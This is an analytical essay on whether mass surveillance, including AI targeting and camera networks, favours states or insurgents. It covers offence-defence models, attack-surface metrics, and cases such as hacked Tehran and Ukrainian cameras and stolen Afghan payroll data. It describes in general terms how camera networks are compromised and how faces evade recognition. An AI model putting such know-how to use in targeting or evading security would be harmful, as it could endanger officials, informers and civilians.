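# Surveillance against insurgency: does the arms race favour the state or the insurgents?

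## What is each side trying to do, and what would it mean for one to be favoured?

An insurgency is a protracted armed campaign against a government or an occupying power by a weaker group that hides among civilians. Examples include the French resistance under German occupation, the Vietcong, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the Islamic State and the armed wing of the African National Congress under apartheid. States have long hunted such groups with police files and paid informers. They now also use street cameras, phone interception, biometric databases and AI software that searches the records. Insurgents respond by changing how they communicate, move and organise, and sometimes by attacking the surveillance systems or stealing their data. Whether this race favours the state or the insurgents depends on what each side wants and on what "favours" means.

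The word "insurgency" implies no judgement about the cause, as the US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012) states explicitly. The guide distinguishes insurgents from purely terrorist organisations by their aim of controlling a population or territory, though most insurgents also use terrorism as a tactic. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (Kott and Skarin, 2016) emphasises the role of civilians, who conceal the fighters and do support work for them. Its definition excludes rebels who fight openly as a recognisable army. Concealment is the feature that matters for a study of surveillance, because an army in uniform can be found without tools such as biometric databases.

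Insurgents seldom need to beat the army. According to the US Government guide, they may hope for a battlefield victory, but also for a popular uprising, foreign intervention, or a war so long that the government prefers to negotiate. Meanwhile, they try to show that the state cannot protect people or run services, and to provoke it into abuses that push neutral civilians towards the insurgents. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, calls this a strategy of the weak, who avoid military defeat and try to win politically and psychologically. Metz writes that most insurgencies never take root, grow strong or reach their objectives.

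The state wants to destroy the insurgent group, or at least keep it to a tolerable size, without losing the population's acceptance. It therefore has to find the insurgents without committing the abuses they hope for.

### The identification problem

The state usually has more force than it can use, because it does not know whom to use it on. An American officer in an Afghan village told a reporter that two out of ten people there wanted to kill you, and "you just have to figure out which two." In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) calls this the identification problem.

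Kalyvas collects figures that give an idea of how much effort and money states spend fighting insurgents. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. In 1993 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, revealed that it spent 44% of its budget on the IRA, which had around 600 fighters and perhaps £5 million. MI5 did not declare its total budget, but even if it was only £200 million, which is surely too low, MI5 would have spent more than 17 times what the IRA had.

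Insurgents are hard to identify for two reasons. A fighter can drop his gun in a field and start hoeing, and the neighbours who saw him do it may keep quiet out of sympathy or fear. Sensors are better suited to spotting the disguised fighter than to getting his neighbours to talk. *Counterinsurgency, Security Forces, and the Identification Problem*, a book built on three case studies, argues that civilians keep quiet partly because of how security forces behave, and that they help to identify militants when the forces show that they respect civilian safety, even when this puts the forces at greater short-term risk.

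The kind of violence a state can use depends on what it knows. Kalyvas calls violence selective when it targets individuals for what they have done, and indiscriminate when it targets people for where they live or what group they belong to. A Filipino who watched the US Army fight insurgents around 1900 described it as a "blind giant", strong enough to destroy the enemy but unable to find him. Armies that cannot find the insurgents tend to attack whoever is nearby.

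Indiscriminate violence by the state can backfire. If obeying the state does not keep a person safe, joining the insurgents adds little risk and may even be safer. In occupied Poland, members of the resistance often had better identity papers than other people, answers ready for the police, and an organisation that would try to bribe them out of prison. Kalyvas proposes that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war, but he calls this a conjecture because nobody has good controlled comparisons, and he reports a counterexample. In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece and shot all 207 male inhabitants. Men from the surrounding villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out, and resistance in the area faded over the winter. The partisans were then too weak to protect anyone. In 1943 and 1944, when they had become strong, German reprisals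 no longer had this effect. How much a state harms itself by hitting the wrong people thus seems to depend on whether anyone else can protect them.

Kalyvas argues that states use indiscriminate violence despite its drawbacks mostly because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence, which requires information about individuals. The security case for mass surveillance is essentially that technology can reduce the resources needed for selective violence.

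Insurgents also have an identification problem, since any recruit or neighbour may be working for the state. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action. By 1983 the communist government of Afghanistan had placed 1,300 agents in insurgent units. Fear of informers does damage even where there are few. Communist rebels in the Philippines, for example, killed hundreds of their own members and supporters in a purge between 1986 and 1988.

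### From a sensor to an arrest

Pervasive monitoring is the continuous collection of data on a whole population, not only on suspects. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), a statement for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, says that it differs from other monitoring in being indiscriminate and very large in scale, rather than in using new techniques. Collecting data does not by itself find anybody. To make an arrest, the state has to complete five steps: sense activity, link the records to a person, flag that person, verify the flag, and act.

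Sensing needs coverage of the places and channels that insurgents use. AI helps by transcribing and translating calls and by recognising faces or number plates, so that no officer has to watch every feed. Kalyvas thought physical evidence such as photographs and captured documents was hard to obtain, hard to interpret and of limited value in areas that neither side controls. His book predates the smartphone, and such material is now far easier to obtain, though not necessarily easier to interpret.

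Linking means attaching a face to a name, a phone to its holder, or a payment to an address. It needs reliable registers, and it can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a family sharing one phone. Software can now join records across databases that nobody could have compared by hand. Muhanad Seloom's *Will Israel’s Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes how the Lavender and Gospel systems, developed by Israel's signals-intelligence Unit 8200 and used by the army in Gaza, merge phone records, social networks and intercepted messages.

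At the flagging step, a model turns the merged record into a risk score. Whatever the software, somebody has to choose the score above which a person becomes a suspect, and lowering that threshold catches more insurgents but also more innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes AI as moving the state's uncertainty into models, thresholds and security reviews rather than removing it. The article adds a difficulty specific to frightened populations. People who know they are being watched censor themselves, so the model learns from distorted behaviour.

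Verification needs time and a second kind of evidence. In Gaza, whistleblowers told +972 Magazine that officers approved some AI-nominated targets in as little as 20 seconds, while Israeli officials insist that humans remain in control of the decision. War on the Rocks puts the number of strikes in the first 35 days at 15,000, or about 430 a day. Reviewing each strike for an hour would have taken about 54 analysts working eight-hour shifts. This estimate is crude, since one strike can involve several nominated people and trained analysts are scarce in a war, but it suggests that reviews were short more because of the campaign's pace than because there were too few people to do them. Seloom also gives the case for AI targeting, which is that software does not tire or seek revenge, and that human-led targeting in Gaza in 2008–09 and 2014 killed many civilians too. AI might reduce errors if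 the rules are strict and the assumptions sound, but it also lets an army apply permissive rules faster.

Cheaper sensing may make verification by human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article from the CIA, argues that AI also makes fabrication easier, so someone with known and tested sources has to corroborate what machines collect. In Mali, for example, Russia's Africa Corps had plenty of technical intelligence but few human sources, and according to Small Wars Journal's *“The Eyes See, the Hands Do”* (2026), it misread what the jihadist group JNIM intended with its fuel blockade of the capital, Bamako. The article recommends using AI to combine both kinds of intelligence early.

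Then somebody has to arrest the suspect, recruit them as an informer, or order a strike. AI can rank the targets and guide the weapon, but it cannot guarantee that a policeman will enter a hostile district at night. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime that can see its opponents still needs people to enforce its orders, and that those people can shirk, disobey or change sides.

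The chain succeeds only if all five steps work. If each step works 80% of the time for any given insurgent, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Perfect sensors would raise that only to 41% if the other four steps stayed the same.

### Attackers who defend and defenders who attack

The state is defending when it guards ministries, officials and its own databases, but it is on the offensive when it searches for insurgents. The insurgents attack targets, but every day they also have to defend their secrecy.

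Farrell and Tschofenig use "attack" in a technical sense, to mean any interception of a communication against the wishes of the people communicating, whether a criminal does it for money or a government does it to prevent a murder. Their point is about engineering, not legitimacy. An internet protocol cannot distinguish a well-meaning eavesdropper from a malicious one, so a design that resists one also resists the other.

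This swap of roles matters because whichever side is attacking gets the attacker's advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects the standard arguments from the study of computer conflict. Attackers need only one success, and they choose when and whom to strike, while defenders shape the environment and can observe it. In a bombing campaign, the insurgents have the attacker's advantages, and the state has to stop them every day. When the state hunts the insurgents, it gains those advantages, because the insurgents have to protect every courier and safe house, and one informer may be enough to defeat them.

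Lohn also lists a counter-argument, that an attacker has to get through all the defences, not just the outermost one. Separate cells give insurgents something like those further layers, because a captured member can betray only the few people he knows. Metz expects future insurgencies to organise as networks so that they can survive AI-based intelligence in this way, but notes that such groups, though hard to eradicate, struggle to gather enough power to replace a state.

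A claim that AI "favours defence" therefore leaves open who benefits. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, regard most advanced AI as neutral, since the same pattern recognition can detect an intrusion or help an intruder escape detection. They expect the advantage to differ from one use to the next. Even a single purchase can help both sides, as when a new camera network helps the state to search but also adds to its attack surface (the points at which an opponent can enter, deceive, blind or steal from a system).

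### Three meanings of "favoured"

International relations scholars make such comparisons using the offence-defence balance. Informally, this is how easy it is to attack relative to how easy it is to defend. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it for conquest as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of the defender's, the balance is 3:1.

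Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, widen the idea beyond conquest. They write the expected success of an attack as a function of what both sides invest:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is the chosen measure of success. The ratio can change as both sides spend more. They also insist that a balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. This condition matters for insurgencies because their success is harder to define than an army's capture of a province. S could stand for one bomb, another year of survival, or the fall of the government. Lohn finds the same problem in computer conflict, where people use "balance" to refer to spending, damage, coercion or difficulty, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

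Either side in the contest between surveillance and insurgency could be favoured in three senses. A side may be *cheaper per move*, meaning that its action costs less than the opponent's answer to it. The cost-exchange ratio measures this by dividing what the defending side spends to stop one attack by what that attack cost to mount. A side may get a *better return on the next unit of spending*, measured by how much F changes when A or D rises by a dollar, rather than by how much either side has spent so far. Or a side may be *more likely to win the conflict*, given the money, people and patience that both have.

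A side can spend far less per move and still lose, as an invented example shows. A group of 300 insurgents mounts 100 attacks a year at $2,000 each. The state stops half of them, spending $100,000 on guards and barriers for each one it stops. That is fifty times what the attack cost the insurgents, but the state's total is only $5 million a year from a budget of $2 billion, which it can sustain indefinitely. The insurgents run short of people. Each attack leaves traces that lead, on average, to 1.5 arrests, so the group loses 150 members a year, recruits only 100, and is gone in six years.

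More money would not save the insurgent group. Another $20,000 a year would pay for ten more attacks, but the group would lose 15 more members and end sooner, in under five years. If the state spent another $1 million a year on guards, ten more attacks would fail, but the conflict would be no shorter. Spending the same sum on investigators would raise arrests to 1.7 per attack and end the group in a little over four years. The insurgents would do better to attack half as often, provided that recruits kept joining a group they heard less about.

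Now suppose the state is an occupying power whose parliament will bring the troops home after four years of attacks at the original rate. The group wins, even though it has only 100 members left when the last soldier leaves.

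## Does each new sensor give the enemy something more to attack?

Almost every new sensor gives the enemy something more to attack, but how much varies enormously. A camera that records onto its own memory card exposes only one view of a street. If it sends its pictures to a server that holds all the city's other feeds, an intruder who reaches the server can watch the whole city. The state's risk depends less on how many sensors it owns than on how it connects them, what it stores, and what it stops doing once it trusts them.

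### How to measure an attack surface

The idea comes from software security, where Michael Howard first applied it informally to the Windows operating system. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, turned it into a general method, and Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, published a journal version. The method describes a system's attack surface as three sets:

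⟨M, C, I⟩

M contains the entry and exit points, the parts of the software that receive data from outside or send it out. C contains the channels an outsider can use to connect. I contains stored data that both the system and an outsider can reach, such as a settings file. For a street camera, M would include the login routine, C the network connection, and I the settings and recordings.

Simply counting these items would mislead, because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore weight each item by the harm an attacker could do with it, divided by the work of gaining access to it. They call this the damage potential-effort ratio (*der*) and add up the ratios within each set:

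⟨Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d)⟩

Suppose, as an invented example, that the login to one camera allows one unit of harm for one unit of effort, a ratio of 1. The administrator's login to the central server allows 10,000 units of harm for 100 units of effort, a ratio of 100. In a plain count, the server's login is just one more item, but in the weighted measure it counts as much as a hundred camera logins.

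The scores depend on judgement, and the metric's inventors meant it for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program. A high score means that an attacker could exploit whatever flaws the software has with less effort and do more harm, not that the software has many flaws. The metric also covers only attacks that send data in or take data out, so cutting a camera's cable would not count.

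Surveillance calls for a somewhat broader view, because a sensor can expose its owner in four ways:

- An opponent can hijack the feed and watch what the state is watching.
- An opponent can steal the database, which holds the past as well as the present.
- An opponent can blind or deceive the sensor, so that the state sees nothing or sees something false.
- The state can come to depend on the sensor and withdraw the patrols and informers who would have noticed what it missed.

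The metric accounts well for hijacking and theft but poorly for dependence, which is a matter of the state's habits rather than its equipment.

### Ten thousand cameras and one server

Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras, and intruders have a 0.1% chance of getting into each one in a given year, independently of the others. On average they will get into 10 a year. In any year they are almost certain to get into at least one, but the chance that they get into more than 20 is less than 0.2%.

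Now suppose that all the feeds run through one server, which intruders also have a 0.1% chance of entering each year. The average loss is still 10 cameras a year (0.001 × 10,000), but the intruders get all 10,000 at once, on average one year in 1,000. That is probably worse, because they could use 10,000 cameras to follow a minister across the city, which they couldn't do with ten scattered ones. Doubling the number of cameras would raise the average scattered loss from 10 to 20 a year, and the loss from a breached server from 10,000 to 20,000.

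The standard reply is segmentation, dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. With ten separate servers of 1,000 cameras each, the chance of losing at least one server in a year rises to about 1%, but a single breach exposes only a tenth of the cameras. Losing all ten by independent accidents is practically impossible. However, an analyst following a suspect across the city now has to search ten systems. Joining records makes pervasive monitoring useful but also makes a breach so damaging, so a state that segments its data completely gives up much of the benefit of monitoring.

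Segmentation also works less well when the separated parts are alike. *Inside Operation CameraSwarm* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in 2026 a single attacker took over more than 14,000 cameras in Ukraine and Russia, all made by the Chinese company Dahua. A weakness shared by thousands of cameras can let one attacker take over many of them, much as a central server would, even if the cameras are not connected to each other. The manufacturer's cloud service, which lets owners watch remotely, also weakened segmentation by making cameras behind firewalls reachable, according to *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026).

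Segmentation also delays intruders less than it used to. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how long intruders take to move from their first foothold to another part of a network. The average fell from almost 100 minutes in 2021 to about half an hour in the latest report.

### Hijacked feeds

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his offices in Tehran. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had been accessing nearly all of the city's traffic cameras for years and sending the images to servers in Israel. The article, reprinted in The News as *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), describes one camera that showed where officials' bodyguards parked their own cars. Software added the guards' addresses, working hours, routes to work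 and the officials they usually protected.

The claim rests on two unnamed people. *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek later that month, also relies on two unnamed people, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, who may be the same two. Israel has not confirmed the story. On the record, a senior Iranian politician warned in September 2025 that Israel controlled all the cameras at Tehran's intersections, and in May 2026 the director of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, blamed "backdoors" in the city's video system. These accounts are hard to explain if Israel had no access to the cameras, but the claim that it had access to "nearly all" of them is less certain.

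It is much less clear how much the cameras mattered. They were one of hundreds of sources, according to the Financial Times, and the CIA had more concrete intelligence from a human informant. Uren adds that such feeds lose value once bombing starts, because people abandon their routines. The cameras were probably most useful in the years before the strike, when Israel was learning what an ordinary day looked like.

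In Iran, new sensors gave an enemy something more to attack within weeks. The government had installed tens of thousands of cameras in the capital in response to protests. When it added more in December 2025 to watch demonstrators, Israel got into those as well, a regional official told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). The new feeds helped Israel identify members of the Basij, the paramilitary force that the government uses for security.

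Russia does the same over a wider area. In *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (July 2026), the Dutch general and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, warned that at least one Russian service systematically breaks into internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, in other EU and NATO countries, and in Ukraine. It uses image-recognition software to look for military vehicles and their cargo. The Dutch services write that Russia uses the results to kill soldiers and destroy equipment in Ukraine, but they have not seen it use them for attacks elsewhere. This is an official attribution, but the intelligence behind it remains secret.

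Most of the cameras involved do not belong to any government. *Video Cameras Are Everywhere—and Now They Are Being Hacked for War* (Michaels, Peled and Czerny, 2026), a Wall Street Journal survey published in October, begins with a poultry farmer in northern Israel who found that the app for the camera outside his chicken coop had switched to Arabic. The camera also had a view of Israeli forces moving near the Lebanese border. The article puts the number of internet-connected cameras worldwide at 1.2 billion. Hackers broke into more than 250 in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Hacking of Hundreds of Cameras near Strategic Sites* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the survey. Israeli specialists suspect a hostile state but have not identified the attackers.

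The military value of a hacked camera is easy to exaggerate. Iranian hackers gained access to a street camera facing Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science before an Iranian missile hit the institute in June 2025, but NEWSru.co.il notes that there is no evidence that the camera guided the missile. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, thinks that Iran uses cameras to support missile operations and to assess the damage afterwards, and only perhaps before a launch. It adds that a burst of attempts to break into cameras may warn the defender of a coming strike.

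Better maintenance is the obvious defence against hijacking. Patches had been available since 2017 for some of the flaws that attackers used against cameras in the Middle East, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Dutch services recommend updates, new passwords, separate networks and narrower fields of view. Ukraine's security service found about 40,000 risky cameras and had them secured, pointed elsewhere or blocked, so states can do this on a large scale.

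But somebody has to be responsible for each camera. Zorz (2026), in *AI will not fix a governance problem in your camera estate*, interviews Rob Janssens of the manufacturer Hikvision about systems whose installer has gone and whose administrator password nobody has. Hikvision has an interest in blaming owners rather than equipment, but the problem is real. A security engineer told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected feeds worldwide.

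### When the state's own agents are the ones hiding

Detectives, spies and informers can also be tracked through phones and cameras that other people control. The US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) reports that in 2018 someone connected to the Sinaloa drug cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The FBI was then working on the case of the cartel's leader, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official, the assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and locations. According to the FBI, the hacker also followed the official through the city's cameras and identified the people the official met. The case agent said that the cartel used the information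 to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

The inspector general's account relies on the FBI, which got part of the story from a person close to the cartel. The published version does not say how many people were killed or how the hacker got into the cameras. A cartel also differs from an insurgency in that it wants money more than power over a country. Still, the cartel is a clandestine armed group that used a government's sensors to find government informers, and an insurgent group would want to do the same.

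The FBI calls the wider problem "ubiquitous technical surveillance", meaning the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. It divides the data into five types: cameras and physical observation, signals from phones and other devices, payments, travel records, and online activity. Exploiting this data often requires no hacking. The audit cites a 2015 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90% of the time. In another case, the head of a crime family searched a suspected informant's call log for numbers connected to law enforcement.

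Some FBI and CIA officials described this threat as "existential", but the FBI was slow to organise against it. In December 2022 the inspector general warned that the FBI's response was disjointed. The FBI then declared the problem a top-tier risk and appointed a "red team" of senior officials to find the bureau's weaknesses. When the auditors asked for the resulting analysis, they received a single page of generalities. The counterintelligence division had already written a much more detailed study, *Anatomy of a Case*, on how surveillance could expose a typical investigation. The office in charge of the red team did not know of it until the auditors asked.

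The audit also describes a later data breach that revealed gaps in the FBI's procedures for responding to one. It makes four recommendations:

- record every known weakness in the plan for reducing the risk
- finish a strategy that gives named officials the authority to carry it out
- settle who is in charge when an incident occurs
- make advanced training more widely available

The FBI neither accepted nor rejected these but promised to act on them. If an agency with the FBI's money and experience had no complete list of its own exposures, police forces in poorer countries with insurgencies probably don't have one either.

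### Stolen databases

A stolen database can reveal whom the state suspects, which may be more useful to an opponent than a camera feed. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had entered systems that American phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that Chinese hackers had copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders, but did not say publicly whose information it was. A list of wiretap targets could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans had discovered, or show an insurgent group which cells to abandon.

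American law requires phone companies to be able to tap their customers' lines, so the companies could not simply remove the wiretapping systems that hackers might attack. Isolating those systems is difficult too, as a later international advisory on an overlapping set of hackers shows. These hackers concentrate on the large routers at the core of telephone and internet networks, then use trusted connections to approach other systems, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MIVD and AIVD confirm router access by China-linked Salt Typhoon*.

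The Taliban got hold of the Afghan state's records when they won the war in 2021. The Intercept reported that August that they had seized American handheld devices for scanning irises and fingerprints. MIT Technology Review argued later that month that the devices held little data and that the greater danger was the Afghan army and police payroll system, which held about half a million records, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for each recruit. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2022 that the Taliban controlled several such systems. It also cited press reports from 2016 and 2017, when the Taliban were still insurgents, that fighters had used biometric scanners to pick out members of the security forces on buses and kill them. Nobody has established how many people the Taliban found after 2021 through the databases rather than through neighbours or paper files.

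The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, an anonymous group opposed to President Alexander Lukashenko, took state data without capturing any territory. In 2021 they announced that they had copied interior ministry databases, including passport records, lists of police informers and recordings from wiretaps. They published samples and worked with exiled former police officers. Data the state had used to identify protesters could now be used to identify the police. The Cyber Partisans are not strictly insurgents, because they do not fight an armed campaign. Their leaks also did not bring down the government.

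Keeping less data limits this kind of damage. A police force that deletes its footage after 30 days instead of a year loses about a twelfth as much in a single theft. But deletion does not help against a hijacked feed, because the intruder keeps a separate copy. Even if Tehran had erased its recordings every night, Israel would still have had years of them. The state may also need months of old records to work out whom a newly identified suspect used to meet. The case for keeping less is strongest for fingerprints and iris scans, because people cannot replace them after a theft as they would a password.

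### Blinding, deception and dependence

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the first strikes on Iran that American cyber and space operations had disrupted the country's communications and sensor networks. The Financial Times reported that Israel also interfered with about a dozen phone towers near Pasteur Street, so that the guards' phones seemed busy to anyone trying to warn them. Uren recounts that Iran shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attacks. This was its usual response to unrest, and perhaps only partly a defence against hackers, but a state loses more by disconnecting a system when it relies on that system more heavily.

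Russia suffered a smaller loss of the same kind when the mere fear of an attack led it to switch off some of its own cameras for a time. Two people told the Financial Times that after Khamenei's death, Russia shut down parts of the special camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, and turned the system back on only after engineers had tried to seal it off from the internet.

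Deceiving a sensor is cheaper than disrupting it and needs no access to the network. The Irish Times article reports that a drone filmed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar shortly before his death in Gaza but did not recognise him, because goggles and a scarf hid his face and ears. A missed face does little harm if soldiers are searching anyway, as they were there, but it does more if officers have come to rely on the lack of an alert as proof that nobody is there. This kind of dependence contributed to the failure of the Gaza border fence in October 2023.

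### Who did the exploiting?

States were responsible for most of these operations, including all those known to have used software to search large amounts of footage. Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all broken into an enemy's cameras, and hackers linked to China broke into the wiretap systems. These are rich organisations with full-time hackers, and several had years to prepare. Their successes prove the weaknesses exist, but not that a few hundred fighters could make similar use of them.

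The non-state cases are fairly numerous, but only the Taliban and Hamas were insurgencies. The others include the cartel, the Cyber Partisans, an Iranian exile group that leaked footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and another group that claimed in 2022 to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. The Taliban got most of their data by taking over the country, so the best evidence about insurgents hacking a functioning state comes from Hamas.

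Before its attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas had access to dozens of Israeli security cameras, many of them inside kibbutzim near Gaza, according to Israel Hayom's *Jaw-dropping* (2024). Its fighters kept using some of them during the battles in those communities, according to a longer Israel Hayom article. The Israeli army admits that it knew of the problem and did not treat it as urgent. But Hamas was not a typical insurgency. It governed Gaza, and its military intelligence department had 2,100 members, with equipment and training from Iran and Hezbollah.

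Even so, an insurgent group may need to see much less than a state does. Israel wanted to track many officials in a city of millions, whereas Hamas wanted to see a few villages and the patrols around them. In late 2022 Team OneFist, an international group of volunteer hackers who help Ukraine, took control of a single camera on a tall building in Sevastopol and used it to follow a helicopter to an airbase they had not known about. Ukrainian forces soon struck the base, according to Aleksieiev (2026), in *WSJ: Russia and Ukraine Hack Cameras to Find Targets*, a Ukrainian summary of the Wall Street Journal survey. An attacker who can choose the target can often do without city-wide analysis, though the volunteers needed an air force to act on what they saw.

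AI could narrow the gap between insurgents and states in two ways, by finding software flaws and by searching footage. *AI found TikTok flaw that could expose a phone's camera* (2026) reports that the American start-up DepthFirst modified GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to look for weaknesses in software. It found a chain of flaws in open-source components used by TikTok. In a demonstration, a DepthFirst employee used them to remotely access a phone's camera and photographs while the app was in use. TikTok fixed the flaws before the story was published.

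A small company can therefore now find serious flaws without building its own model. DepthFirst's staff are professionals, though, and phones are better defended than most street cameras. New flaws matter less where old ones still work, and attacks on cameras have mostly relied on weak passwords and outdated software. AI-assisted discovery should make more difference to central servers and phone networks, whose owners do install updates. Those owners can run the same tools before attackers do and repair what they find, as TikTok did, but the owner of an abandoned camera won't. This will probably widen the gap between maintained and neglected systems rather than give attackers a general advantage.

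Software that searches footage may be the bigger change. According to the Financial Times, Iran got into Israeli cameras but gained little because it could not process the stream of images. Newer software lets an analyst type a description, such as two men handing over a bag, and search thousands of hours of video for it. One firm that sells such a tool to Israeli intelligence has 15 employees, which suggests the technology will not stay with a few governments for long. No insurgent group is publicly known to have searched stolen footage this way yet. Hamas's record suggests such a group would start with the places it already plans to attack.

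### When a sensor is worth its exposure

Reducing the attack surface does not always improve safety. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling a security program, which reduces a computer's attack surface without necessarily making it more secure. Similarly, a city with no cameras has no feeds to hijack, but it may have more bombings. Russia's decision to turn Putin's cameras back on suggests that his guards thought them worth the risk. Israel's cyber directorate helped the farmer secure his camera and changed its angle rather than removing it.

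A new sensor makes the state better off on balance if

B > K + Σ Δ(pᵢLᵢ)

Here B is the value of the attacks prevented and insurgents caught because of the sensor, and K is the cost of buying, running and maintaining it. For each of the four kinds of exposure, pᵢ is the yearly chance that it does harm and Lᵢ is the loss if it does. Δ is the change the new sensor causes in the whole system, not just the risk to the sensor itself.

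Suppose a city with 10,000 cameras adds 1,000 more. The new cameras cost $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm. Hijackings of individual new cameras cost another $0.1 million on average, and blinding and dependence together cost $0.5 million. The central database has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and the new footage raises the damage from a breach from $200 million to $230 million, which adds $0.3 million to the expected loss. The total cost is $2.9 million, less than the harm prevented, so the new cameras are worth having.

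Suppose that the new cameras also give intruders an easier way into the database, and the chance of a breach rises from 1% to 3%. The expected loss from a breach then rises from $2 million to $6.9 million. This brings the total cost of the new cameras to $7.5 million, so they now leave the city worse off. In March 2026, the head of Israel's cyber directorate said it had blocked 50 attempts to hack cameras that could have led to wider network intrusions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*.

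Few governments could estimate these figures with any confidence, least of all the chance of a breach. They also have a reason to leave some out, because the losses often fall on other people. The recruits and village elders in the Afghan payroll system had no say in how much it recorded, and many of the officials who designed it were safely abroad when the Taliban took Kabul. A ministry that counts only its own losses will buy some sensors that make the country less safe.

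## How does monitoring expose the insurgents' own organisation?

Insurgents are also vulnerable to surveillance, mainly through their members, messages, payments, journeys and suppliers. The state can use any one of these to find the others. In December 1999, for example, US border agents stopped Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, because he was fumbling and sweating. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, suggest that he might have got through if he had not caught malaria in Afghanistan.

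Suppliers are a weak point because they often also deal with ordinary criminals. Atkinson and Wein model a government that cannot easily detect terrorists directly, so it investigates criminal networks and then checks whether any of the criminals it finds are terrorists.

A group could reduce its exposure by writing nothing down and rarely meeting. Its leaders would then struggle to control what the members did.

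### The terrorist's dilemma

In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines a problem facing the leaders of terrorist groups, a term he uses to include many insurgencies. Leaders need communication and records to control their members, but both help the state to find the group.

Leaders need control because their fighters often want different things from them. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, gives three reasons for this difference. People who are good at violence tend to favour more of it than is politically useful, fighters in hiding know less than their leaders about the political effects of an attack, and isolation leads fighters to value action for its own sake. In 2005 the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq wrote to a cell in Ramadi that if it did not choose its victims more carefully, people would "start fighting us in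 the streets". They also summoned the cell's leader to a meeting two days later. Both the letter and the meeting were security risks, and the Americans did obtain the letter.

Shapiro and Siegel explain why a secret organisation would keep files, using a model in which a leader gives a middleman money for an attack and the middleman decides how much to spend on it and how much to keep. The leader sees only whether the attack succeeded, which depends partly on luck. If there were an endless supply of equally good middlemen, the leader could permanently dismiss anyone who failed. But few people are willing to join, so the leader may have just one good middleman and one bad one. When the good one fails, the leader's best response may be to punish him by using the bad one for a while, then take him back. This works only if both sides remember what happened, and because leaders are likely to die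 or go to prison, the organisation needs a written record.

To see how common such records are, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of violent underground groups from 1880 onwards. The writers described serious problems of control in 57 of them, and record-keeping that could have helped the authorities in 25. The Mau Mau, who fought British rule in Kenya, required commanders to give village leaders receipts for food they took. The memoirs are not a random sample, and only eight came from jihadi groups. However, the writers probably left out some of the paperwork because it makes dull reading.

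An insurgent group's records can do it serious harm if the state captures them. In November 1986 French police found a large store of documents belonging to ETA, the Basque separatist group, in a chair factory, and used them in a series of damaging raids. When they caught one of ETA's top leaders the following year, he was carrying a chart of the organisation.

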